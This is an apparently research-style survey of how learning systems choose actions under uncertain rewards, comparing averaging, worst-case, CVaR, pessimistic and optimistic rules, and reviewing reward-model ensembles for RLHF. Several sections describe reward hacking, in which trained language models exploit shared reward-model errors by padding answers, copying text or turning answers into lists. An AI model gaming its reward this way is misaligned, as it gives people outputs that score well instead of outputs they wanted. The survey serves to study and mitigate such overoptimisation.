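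A robot that averages over reward functions can still avoid lava if its prior assigns enough probability to disasters. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the reward, but the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the unknown terrain will subtract 100. The shortcut then averages −4. One general argument for such a prior is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a large and unfamiliar change is more likely to harm them than to help. With this prior, the robot can still take a gamble that is likely enough to succeed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their worst-case planner also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold", and they expect that asking the designer will be key to solving this.

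### When the prior decides

The main objection to averaging is that the data may never correct the prior. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

P(R1 | data) / P(R2 | data) = [P(R1) / P(R2)] × [P(data | R1) / P(data | R2)].

In the cache example, R1 and R2 predict the same judgements of the agent's summaries, so the last ratio is always 1. However many judgements people make, a team that starts with *p* at 0.3 will keep the status quo, a team that starts at 0.4 will compress the files, and a team that starts at 0.5 will delete them.

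Data can still rule out other candidates. If the prior gives R1 and R2 30% each and a third reward 40%, evidence against the third can raise R1 and R2 to 50% each, but it cannot favour one over the other. Under partial identification, then, Bayesians cannot defend a prior by saying, as they often do, that enough data will outweigh it.

Bayesians reply that worst-case rules also depend on a choice of which rewards to admit. Suppose someone proposes a candidate R3, under which people care most about having enough free space to keep working. Under R3, S is worth −5, H is worth 4 and B is worth 10. The worst cases become −5 for S, 0 for H and −3 for B. Maximin gives every admitted candidate the same standing, however improbable it is, so it switches from S to H. An averaging agent that gives R3 a probability of 0.1% lowers its value for S by only 0.007.

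Minimax regret also has an implicit prior. In the cache example, its best mixture is 5/7 H and 2/7 B. This mixture is also optimal for an averaging agent when *p* is exactly 3/7, where H and B tie. At this value of *p*, learning the true reward would be worth the most, about 2.86, which equals the mixture's largest regret. Someone who minimises the largest regret therefore acts as if R1 had a probability of 3/7, whatever the reasons for or against R1.

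This reply leaves the choice of prior open, but it makes disagreement about the prior easier to examine. In this example, developers who average don't need to agree on an exact *p*, only on whether it is above 3/7, below 1/3 or in between. If reasonable people disagree about which side of a threshold *p* is on, averaging gives them no neutral way to settle the disagreement, and they need a different kind of feedback.

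### Averaging over the worst cases

Some rules keep the probabilities but give bad cases more influence. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure long used in finance, is the average over the worst share of cases. If *q* is that share, then

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (average of max(0, σ − reward)) / *q*].

With a finite list of candidate rewards, σ only needs to be tried at each of the option's possible payoffs. For B at even odds, with *q* at 80%, setting σ to −3 gives −3 and setting it to 10 gives 10 − 6.5/0.8 = 1.875, so the CVaR is the larger value, 1.875. This is the average payoff over the worst 80% of outcomes, which includes the whole 50% chance of −3 and 30 percentage points of the chance of 10.

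| Share of cases in the average | S | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 50% or less (worst case) | 2 | 0 | −3 |

Unlike the variance penalties for ensembles, CVaR can never put an option below its worst candidate.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mix the two measures and choose the policy that maximises

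λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

They argue that the right λ depends on the job. A robot vacuum cleaner can act on the average when it meets an unfamiliar floor pattern, but a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object should be more cautious. Still, a car that considered only the worst cases might never merge onto a busy highway. In the cache example, with CVaR taken over the worst half of cases, S is best when λ is below 2/3, H between 2/3 and 6/7, and B above 6/7. The rule has the same effect here as multiplying *p* by λ, which changes the probability of R1 from 1/2 to λ/2. With more candidates, the worst cases can differ from option to option, so there may be no single prior that ranks the options as the rule does.

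One test by Brown and colleagues concerns a factory that can replace a machine's parts or let the machine age. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing usually costs little but occasionally a great deal. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from the prior and took CVaR over the worst 1%. With λ at 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ at 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values slightly lowered average reward but greatly improved the worst cases.

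In a second test, a robot saw one demonstration, which stayed on white cells and left the penalty for red cells unclear. At the most cautious setting, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell when the measure was total reward, because some candidate reward functions also penalized white cells. It avoided red cells when the measure was reward relative to the demonstrator. A team that chooses CVaR therefore also has to choose what, if anything, to compare the reward with.

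Both versions beat an older worst-case method and a risk-neutral one. However, Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies under rewards drawn from the robot's own beliefs, so the comparison does not test whether those beliefs were right.

Their method needs a list of states and a known model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* by scoring each trial run under every sampled reward, which takes more computation but no extra trials. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies the same mixture to diffusion models, which generate images and other content by gradually removing noise.

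### Learning when to ask for help

Another intermediate rule, *k*-of-*N* optimisation, goes back to work by Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling in 2012. It repeats three steps:

1. It samples *N* reward functions from the agent's beliefs.
2. It finds the *k* under which the current policy does worst.
3. It adjusts the policy to do better on the average of those *k*.

When *k* equals *N*, the rule is plain averaging. As *N* grows, it approaches CVaR over the worst *k*/*N* of cases. With 1-of-2 in the cache example at even odds, three quarters of the sampled pairs include R2. B then averages 0.25, H averages 1.5, and S wins with 2, whereas H wins with 3-of-4.

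Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues tested whether this rule produces caution that nobody programmed in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025). They trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict rewards for 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Naming the right digit earned 1, naming a wrong one earned 0, and an eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, for which it had never received a reward.

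An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. An agent using 1-of-20 asked on 89% of them and on 68% of the letters. Most of the letters it did not ask about, such as *o* and *s*, look like digits. On familiar digits, it asked less than 2% of the time and was nearly as accurate as the other agents.

These high rates depended on running the optimisation separately for each image. When one policy had to cover a whole set of images, 1-of-20 asked for help on only 29% of the clothing, and none of the *k*-of-*N* policies asked for help on more than 6% of the letters. The rule then selects the reward functions that are worst on average over the set, which may be quite favourable for a particular image. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in Lavaland, where taking the worst reward separately at each step worked better than taking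 one worst reward for the whole route.

Three further tasks made the cautious choice harder to find:

- **No help action.** Higher digits earned more when right and cost more when wrong, from a gain of 1 or a loss of 0.22 for zero to a gain of 10 or a loss of 1.22 for nine. On unfamiliar images, the more robust agents chose lower digits.
- **Help that is sometimes unavailable.** Asking earned 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available and lost 1.22 when it was not. The robust agents asked far more often than the others when help was available. They never asked when it was not, and fell back on low digits.
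- **Driving.** Obstacles appeared only beside the road in training and then on the road in the test. The robust agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed.

These are small problems, and the method requires the agent to know exactly what its actions lead to. Caution also depended on the amount of training data. In a version of the first task with noisy rewards, agents trained on 1% of the digits showed no extra caution at any robustness setting, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help brings a small, steady reward. With 10% of the digits, robustness increased caution more than it did with all of them.

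The first task does not require risk aversion. At most one of the ten labels can be right, so an agent with no idea which should expect no more than 0.1 from any of them, and averaging would lead it to ask for help, which earns 0.25. An averaging agent skips help only if it gives some label a probability above 25%, which is hard to justify for a picture of a boot. The single networks were evidently that overconfident, and training against the worst samples compensated for it. This supports the claim that explicit risk aversion is unnecessary in principle, but it also gives developers a practical reason to keep some as a safety margin while their reward models remain overconfident.

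## What the data miss and how many chances remain

In the two-armed bandit example that supported pessimism, the arm with only one recorded pull was the worse one. Suppose instead that arm 2, with one recorded pull, has a true mean of 1, and arm 1, still with 100 recorded pulls, has a true mean of 0. With the same margins as before, the error rates of LCB and UCB swap.

| Rule | Errors when the arm with one pull is worse | Errors when the arm with one pull is better |
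|---|---|---|
| LCB (pessimistic) | 0.03% | 92% |
| Highest sample mean (greedy) | 16% | 16% |
| UCB (optimistic) | 92% | 0.03% |

The penalties and bonuses depend only on the number of pulls, which is the same in both versions. Whether pessimism helps therefore depends on which options the data miss.

### With fixed data, every rule has a bad case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study all three rules as one family. Each rule picks the arm with the highest value of

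sample mean + α/√*n*,

where *n* is the arm's number of records. A negative α gives LCB, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives UCB. They prove that every rule in the family is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided that α is no larger in size than the usual confidence margin.

If every arm's sample mean is within β/√*n* of its true mean, where *n* is the arm's number of records, and α lies between −β and β, then each arm's index is within 2β/√*n* of its true mean. The rule chooses the arm with the highest index, so that arm can be worse than the best one by at most 4β/√*n*min, where *n*min is the smallest number of records for any arm. No rule can do much better in the worst case, because the arm with the fewest records may or may not be the best.

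"Up to a logarithmic factor" can hide a large difference when records are few. If true means lie between 0 and 1, the greedy rule's largest expected loss in the two-armed example is 0.17, while the expected losses of LCB and UCB can each reach 0.92. With data like these, the greedy rule is the best of the three for someone who cares only about the worst case.

Xiao and colleagues also show that for any rule, there are problems on which it loses far more than another minimax-optimal rule, and the ratio has no upper limit as the records grow. A rule that leans towards one arm does well when that arm is better and badly when the other is. When the arm with one pull is better, LCB already loses about 3,000 times as much as UCB.

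### Which options need records

Suppose four arms have true means of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Two have so many records that their estimates are almost exact, and the other two have one record each. If the confidence bounds hold, LCB does at least as well as the best of the well-recorded arms. UCB picks a well-recorded arm only if it is the best arm overall, because the best arm's upper bound is at least 0.9 and any other well-recorded arm's upper bound is lower. But UCB may pick either poorly recorded arm.

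| Well-recorded arms | Most that LCB can lose | Most that UCB can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

LCB needs one good option to be well recorded, while UCB needs every option that is much worse than the best to be well recorded, which is harder to arrange. UCB has the better guarantee only in the last row, where every well-recorded option is worse than every poorly recorded one.

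The same reasoning gives a proposition by Xiao and colleagues. If *m* of *k* arms are well recorded and chance determines which, LCB's bound is better than UCB's with probability at least

1 − *m*!(*k* − *m*)!/*k*!.

This is 1/2 with two arms, 5/6 in the table and more than 99% when five of ten arms are well recorded. The proposition compares guarantees, but simulations gave similar results for actual losses. Xiao and colleagues drew random sets of well-recorded arms and counted how often each rule did best. With two arms, LCB and UCB each did best half the time. As the number of arms grew, LCB's share quickly approached 100%.

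They also built four problems with 100 arms, whose true means were spaced evenly from about 0 to 1. LCB did best when 30% of the records came from either the best arm or the tenth-best. UCB did best when the data contained almost no records of the best arm, or of the ten best, and covered the rest evenly.

### A criterion that favours pessimism

Pessimism needs a further argument if coverage isn't random. Xiao and colleagues offer one in which they judge a rule's loss relative to the difficulty of the problem. They measure difficulty by how accurately someone who knew which arm was best could estimate its value from the data. Under this criterion, LCB is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the relative losses of UCB and the greedy rule can be arbitrarily large.

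In the two-armed example, the sample mean of an arm with 100 pulls is off by 0.08 on average, and that of an arm with one pull by 0.8. Dividing each rule's expected loss by the figure for the better arm gives these ratios:

| Rule | Better arm has 100 pulls | Better arm has one pull |
|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| Greedy | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| UCB | 11.6 | 0.0004 |

With 10,000 pulls of arm 1 instead of 100, the largest ratio stays at about 1.2 for LCB but rises to 20 for the greedy rule and 120 for UCB.

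The criterion discounts LCB's loss of 0.92 because the data contain little information about the better arm. That is reasonable for judging a statistician, who cannot be blamed for missing records, but a patient who receives the worse treatment loses just as much whether or not records were missing. Xiao and colleagues accordingly describe their result as characterising when pessimism is beneficial.

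### What preference data look like

The answers that people compare usually come from a language model that already writes fluently. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as offline learning because those answers come from a reference model or an existing dataset, while the aim is to learn a different policy.

Such data are far from a random subset of possible answers. Nearly every possible string of words is a bad answer that nobody has compared with anything, so UCB's condition fails badly. LCB's condition holds whenever the reference model sometimes gives a good answer and people have compared enough answers like it. The data usually resemble the table rows where the 0.8 arm is well recorded and the 0.9 arm is not, so pessimism gives up a modest improvement to avoid a large loss. Pessimism gives up much more on hard problems that the reference model rarely solves.

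Coverage also varies between tasks. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five public preference datasets. Requests for information make up 51% of the prompts in HelpSteer and 49% in UltraFeedback, two of the five. Editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning each account for only 2% to 6% of prompts across the four general datasets.

Training experiments suggest that a model can get worse at tasks its training data don't cover. Training a Llama model with DPO on only code raised its score on a programming test from 57.9% to 70.7% but lowered its score on a set of science questions from 55.0% to 45.1%. A Qwen model trained on the same data improved at programming without getting worse at science, so narrow data do not always cause this damage.

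A dataset can be less informative than its number of comparisons implies. In the four general datasets, a separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical answers. A penalty based only on the number of comparisons would shrink too quickly for such pairs.

The training method also affects how much coverage is needed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem by Song and others that DPO on a fixed dataset needs the data to cover all the answers a policy might give, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

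A strong KL penalty reduces the need for explicit pessimism. Wu and colleagues prove that their greedy method also works on fixed data if the data cover the reference policy well. The number of comparisons in their guarantee grows in proportion to

exp(2/beta)/beta,

so lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 multiplies it by about 660 million. Plain estimates are therefore a sound choice when the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. When the penalty is weak, the guarantee is too loose to replace a lower bound.

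### When a trial pays for itself

Everything so far assumes that the learner chooses once. Suppose instead that an agent can try a new method that has a 10% chance of working. If it fails, the trial costs 5 and the agent returns to its old method. If it works, the agent gains 1 in every remaining round. With *T* rounds left, the trial is worth on average

0.1 × *T* − 0.9 × 5 = 0.1*T* − 4.5,

which is positive only when *T* is more than 45. An agent with 100 rounds left gains 5.5 on average by trying the method now. If it waits until 50 rounds are left, the average gain is only 0.5. Trials that are worth making should therefore come early.

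A strict pessimist would refuse this trial however many rounds were left, because failure is plausible. A strict optimist would accept it even with one round left, when it loses 4.4 on average. An averaging agent can calculate whether the trial is worthwhile, but its answer depends on the assumed 10% chance of success. If the true chance is 1%, the trial is worthwhile only when more than 495 rounds remain.

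The calculation also assumes that the agent can tell whether the trial worked. In the build-cache example, the agent could not tell this from the summaries, no matter how many rounds were left.

### Switching rules as the horizon grows

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study a learner that starts with a fixed record and then acts for *T* rounds. They compare its rewards with those of the best arm and those of the logging policy, the mix of choices that produced the record. The comparison with the logging policy matters because that policy is often the system already in use, and its owners will not want a replacement that does worse.

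For a single round, LCB is safer than UCB, measured against the logging policy, when some arms have far more records than others. Suppose one arm has 9,991 records and nine others have one each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, LCB may fall short of the logging policy by about 0.01 and UCB by about 1. LCB loses this advantage if all arms have the same number of records.

UCB's ability to correct mistakes matters more over many rounds. LCB's worst-case loss against the best arm grows in proportion to *T*, while UCB's grows with √*T*. With ten arms, 100 records of each and 100,000 rounds remaining, the same rough calculation gives a total loss of 10,000 for LCB and 1,000 for UCB.

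Sentenac and colleagues combine the two rules in an algorithm called OTO, for "offline to online". It sets a benchmark slightly below the best lower bound in the original record and keeps a budget for exploration:

1. It works out which arm UCB would pull.
2. It adds up how far its exploratory pulls, including this one, might fall below the benchmark, using the arms' current lower bounds.
3. It compares this possible shortfall with the surplus that LCB would earn over the benchmark in the other rounds, past and future.
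4. It pulls UCB's arm if the surplus is larger and LCB's arm otherwise.

Suppose the best lower bound is 0.5 and the benchmark is 0.45. A pull of an untested arm might yield no reward and so fall 0.45 short of the benchmark, while each round of LCB exceeds it by at least 0.05. Over 1,000 rounds, OTO can make about 100 such pulls even if all of them yield nothing, but over ten rounds it can make none. If an untested arm turns out to be good, its lower bound rises and frees more of the budget.

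A longer horizon moves OTO from LCB towards UCB. Within a run of known length, however, OTO usually explores first and falls back on LCB if the budget runs out, because early discoveries can be used in more rounds. If the length is unknown, OTO starts with a horizon of two rounds and doubles it each time the run goes on longer, which allows a little more exploration each time.

The guarantee limits OTO's shortfall against the logging policy to slightly more than LCB's. OTO's bound against the best arm is UCB's plus an extra term that grows as the benchmark gets stricter. Developers must still choose how far below LCB the system may fall.

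In simulations, ten arms had 200 records each and a mean reward of 0.5, and ten others had no records. When all the unrecorded arms had a mean of 0.25, LCB did better than UCB over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. When one of them had a mean of 0.75, LCB never tried it and so earned an average of 0.25 less per round than that arm would have given. LCB still beat UCB over 200 rounds, because UCB spent most of them testing bad arms, but UCB did much better over 2,000. OTO's results fell between the two or close to the better one.

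A more realistic test used records of mobile advertisements. Each arm was a model that predicted which advertisement a user would click, and the records covered advertisements that the existing model had chosen. When one new model was better than the existing one, LCB earned more clicks over 3,000 rounds and UCB earned more over 300,000. When the existing model was best, LCB earned more over both lengths. OTO did nearly as well as the better rule in each case, except at settings that made it too cautious or too adventurous.

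The advertising test also shows how an old system's choices can distort a comparison between models. Six new models predicted clicks better than the existing model on advertisements the existing model had chosen, but worse on a representative sample. The model that looked best on the chosen advertisements had a lower error score than the existing model there (0.566 against 0.666), but a higher one on the representative sample (0.640 against 0.394). Picking that model and keeping it did worse than all three adaptive methods.

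### When the task changes

A long record is less useful if the system's next task differs from the one that produced it. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with simulated robots that use recorded data to learn how to move, then practise for 100,000 steps. Its "optimistic" policies maximise predicted reward without a bonus for uncertainty, and its pessimistic ones stay where predictions are reliable. The new tasks changed gravity, friction and the reward. The scores below are averages over four datasets, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

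| Policy before practice | Same task | Novel task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 57.2 | 68.2 |
| Pessimistic | 86.2 | 33.8 |

Every cell has the same number of practice steps, so the horizon alone does not determine which rule works better. The pessimistic policies kept to behaviour that the old data supported, which was a good starting point only while the task stayed the same.

The paper's remedy, HiP3, trains policies with different degrees of caution and uses a UCB rule to choose among five of them at each step. It averaged 77.3 over 12 novel tasks, compared with 59.4 for the next-best method in the main comparison. To pick the five, it first tried up to 100 policies on the new task for up to 500 steps each, which could add 50,000 steps, half the official practice budget. When the researchers picked the five from old data alone, the average on four of the tasks fell only from 82.1 to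 78.4, so the extra trials explain little of the advantage.

### Fresh comparisons for language models

Methods for language models usually treat the choice between pessimism and optimism as binary. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), for example, gives the same term opposite signs for offline and online training, as VPO does. A team that can collect two more rounds of comparisons falls between the offline and online cases.

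*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a few rounds of online DPO can help a great deal without any optimism. The first round moves the policy closer to the best one, so its next answers cover the best policy's answers better. This makes the second round's comparisons more informative, and the improvement continues.

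In theory, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 may take 100 times as many comparisons if a learner is limited to the original model's answers, but only about twice as many if it gets fresh answers in each round. Kim and colleagues also describe a way of choosing which answers to compare that guarantees this kind of convergence in two rounds.

The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that every batch is large enough given the initial coverage. If the best answers are very rare under the reference policy, the first batch may have to be enormous.

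Old comparisons remain useful after new feedback arrives. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a Bayesian algorithm that starts from offline preferences and learns how competent the rater was. It can then rely less on a poor rater's choices as it collects its own rewards.

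## Whether uncertainty estimates can be trusted

Pessimism subtracts an error bar from the estimated reward, and optimism adds one. If the error bar is narrow where the estimate is badly wrong, a pessimistic system picks overrated answers and an optimistic system doesn't test underrated ones.

### The first ensemble experiments

The most common uncertainty estimate is the spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A much larger gold reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the results. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

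With best-of-N and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. Taking the minimum score or subtracting a multiple of the variance prevented overoptimisation with or without flipped labels, but taking the mean did not prevent it when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

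The gold model both labelled the comparisons and judged the answers, so this design rules out any blind spot in the raters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons instead. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They also pulled each pair's scores towards a common zero, so that different models' scores would be comparable when taking their minimum.

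On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest of these reward models were 71.4% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time. Similar accuracy on familiar answers is therefore a poor guide to how reward models will behave once a system optimises against them.

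Reward model ensembles worked best when their members came from separate pretraining runs. With best-of-N on summaries, a larger reward model scored their choices above the starting model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. The method of combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Taking the minimum did worse overall, so the advantage of cautious rules in the earlier experiment did not fully carry over to human data.

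### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. In each case, the ensemble's members all gave the changed outputs higher scores.

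Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but understate it far from the training data. If people slightly prefer longer summaries within the range they have seen, every model in the ensemble may extend that preference to lengths nobody has judged. An ensemble samples the rewards that one training recipe tends to find, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of the feasible set.

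Suppose a padded answer is worth 0 and a terse one is worth 3. Suppose also that every member of the ensemble scores the padded answer 2 points too high and the terse one 2 points too low, and adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Answer | True reward | Ensemble mean | Mean minus two standard deviations | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
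| Terse | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Pessimism and optimism both favour the padded answer, and neither interval contains the true reward. Adding ensemble members makes the mean more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true reward.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for ensembles that average their scores. As the number of members *n* grows, the policy trained on the average approaches the policy that the recipe's typical reward would produce, and the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√*n*. That policy is the right one if the typical reward equals the true reward, but if the members share a bias, the ensemble converges on a biased policy. The constant multiplying 1/√*n* can be as large as exp(2*M*/beta)/beta, where *M* is the largest possible score. With *M* at 1 and beta at 0.1, that is nearly five billion, so the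 theorem guarantees little for an ensemble of practical size.

### Training that uses the disagreement

Ensemble members can also disagree a great deal. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to a simple factual answer about who created Superman. A team that trains only one reward model in effect gets one of these scores at random.

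Their remedy makes the KL penalty depend on the disagreement. For each answer, training maximises

score − variance × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability).

Making an answer ten times as likely adds a penalty of 2.3 times the variance of its score, so the policy shifts less towards answers whose scores are disputed. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of the small language model GPT-2 with this rule and 80 with an ordinary penalty. With the new rule, 5% ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% with the ordinary penalty. The average reward was 0.34 with the new rule and 0.31 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

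The theory assumes that errors are independent across answers and average zero, which rules out a shared bias. Six further comparisons make a similar assumption, because Banerjee and colleagues had a language model give each answer an interval of scores and defined the true reward as the midpoint. The risk fell in all six, from 48% to 41% in the weakest case and from 36% to 7% in the strongest. When ensemble members agree on a mistake, the variance is low, and this rule can be less safe than an ordinary KL penalty. At a variance of 0.01, making an answer ten times as likely adds only 0.023 to the penalty, which barely restrains the policy.

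### Pessimism from a single reward model

Two later methods avoid ensembles. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, need no separate uncertainty estimate at all. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. The reward model picks the best of 64 answers to each prompt.
2. Training lowers the scores of the picked answers relative to a reference policy's answers, while penalising any loss of fit to the recorded comparisons.

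An answer keeps a high score only if lowering it would contradict the comparisons. This resembles the pessimistic version of VPO but has no KL penalty. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy to write summaries and measured how often another language model preferred them to human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
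| After PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe overoptimisation, but the PET model did not. The best results of the two approaches were nearly equal, so the experiment is better evidence that PET can replace the KL penalty than that it produces better summaries. On film reviews, where the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, PET reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO.

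PET's guarantee relies on assumptions instead of an uncertainty estimate. The network must be able to represent the true reward, people must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the comparisons must cover a good policy. If raters preferred padded answers, the second step keeps the scores of those answers high, because lowering them would worsen the fit to the comparisons.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive an error bar from the reward model itself. Their training method calculates each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

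The method asks how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign. The last layer of a reward model multiplies an answer's features by a list of weights *w*. Let *d* be the difference between the answer's features and the group's average features. The advantage is then *w* · *d*, and changing the weights by a vector of length *t* changes the advantage by at most *t* × |*d*|. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

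Δ = |advantage| / |*d*|.

Training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5, but |*d*| is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. Their values of Δ are then 0.5 and 0.05. If ε is 0.1, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so training reinforces the first answer slightly less than usual and discourages the second.

Ono and colleagues tested the method in six combinations of model and task, and it had the highest win rate in five. With the one-billion-parameter model Pythia on summaries, the method beat human-written references 60.0% of the time, according to a gold reward model, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. An ensemble of three smaller reward models with a variance penalty reached 6.1%, below the starting model's 15.7%. In the sixth combination, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries, the method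 reached 66.0%, about the same as ordinary training and well below a rival method's 78.3%. The method still needed a KL penalty, since performance collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

This error bar can also miss errors in what the reward model rewards. Since the advantage is *w* · *d*, Δ depends only on the direction of *d* and is largest when *d* points exactly along *w*. The method therefore rates a score as most reliable when the answer differs from its group only in the quality that the reward model rewards, even if that quality is padding.

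### Which kind of unfamiliarity matters

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that measure how far an answer lies from the preference data. Yu and colleagues attempt this with a caution penalty based on a second network's prediction errors. Their ablation, which replaces one part of the method, shows that the choice of features matters greatly. Each table cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

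| Weight on the penalty | Features of the reward model | Features of a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9%, 71.2% | 78.9%, 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3%, 76.0% | 78.5%, 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1%, 81.0% | 78.1%, 74.9% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 81.3%, 79.8% | 77.0%, 72.9% |

At a weight of 0.8 and N = 512, a penalty based on reward-model features raises accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 3.7 for one based on random features. Increasing the weight of the random-feature penalty also lowers peak accuracy. This penalty prevents some reward hacking at large N but rejects good answers at smaller N, presumably because they are unusual in ways unrelated to the reward. An uncertainty estimate helps only if it is high where this particular reward model is likely to be wrong.

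Even the better penalty measures an answer's distance from the language model's own answers to GSM8K questions, not from the comparisons used to train the reward model. An answer can therefore receive a small penalty even when no comparison supports its score.

### Small ensembles and heavy tails

A small ensemble can give a poor error bar even if its members share no bias. For normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues give the typical relative error of a variance estimated from *K* members as √(2/(*K* − 1)). This error is 71% with five members and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201.

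Selection makes errors in the uncertainty estimates worse. If the true variance is 1, the variance across five ensemble members will fall below 0.1 by chance for about one answer in 57, so about 18 of 1,000 sampled answers would look almost certain when they are not. A rule that subtracts the variance tends to select these answers, which is a form of the optimizer's curse that acts on the variance estimate.

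Reward errors may also be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A normally distributed error exceeds five standard deviations in one direction about once in 3.5 million answers. The rate rises to about once in 620 if errors follow a Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. The 1,000 answers in best-of-1,000 sampling would then usually include at least one such error. A margin of two or three standard deviations gives little protection against it.

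The adversarial formula for pessimism has a related problem. It averages exp(−*r*/beta) over the possible rewards, and this average can be infinite when low rewards have heavy tails. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as a more stable alternative, but it still needs a reasonable number of samples. With five ensemble members, the worst 20% of cases is just the lowest score.

### Calibration

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of winning in each of many comparisons, that answer should win about 70% of them. Ordinary training data make calibration hard because each comparison records only the winner. As Hahami and colleagues point out, a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% confidence produce the same label. They recommend recording the confidence and training with the Brier score, the average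 squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

Pessimism and optimism also need calibrated bounds. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, converts score intervals into bounds on a preference probability. Suppose answer *y* scores 1 and answer *z* scores 0, each with a margin of 0.3. The difference in scores is then between 0.4 and 1.6, so people should prefer *y* between 60% and 83% of the time. If they prefer *y* in only 55% of such pairs, the lower bound is 5 percentage points too high.

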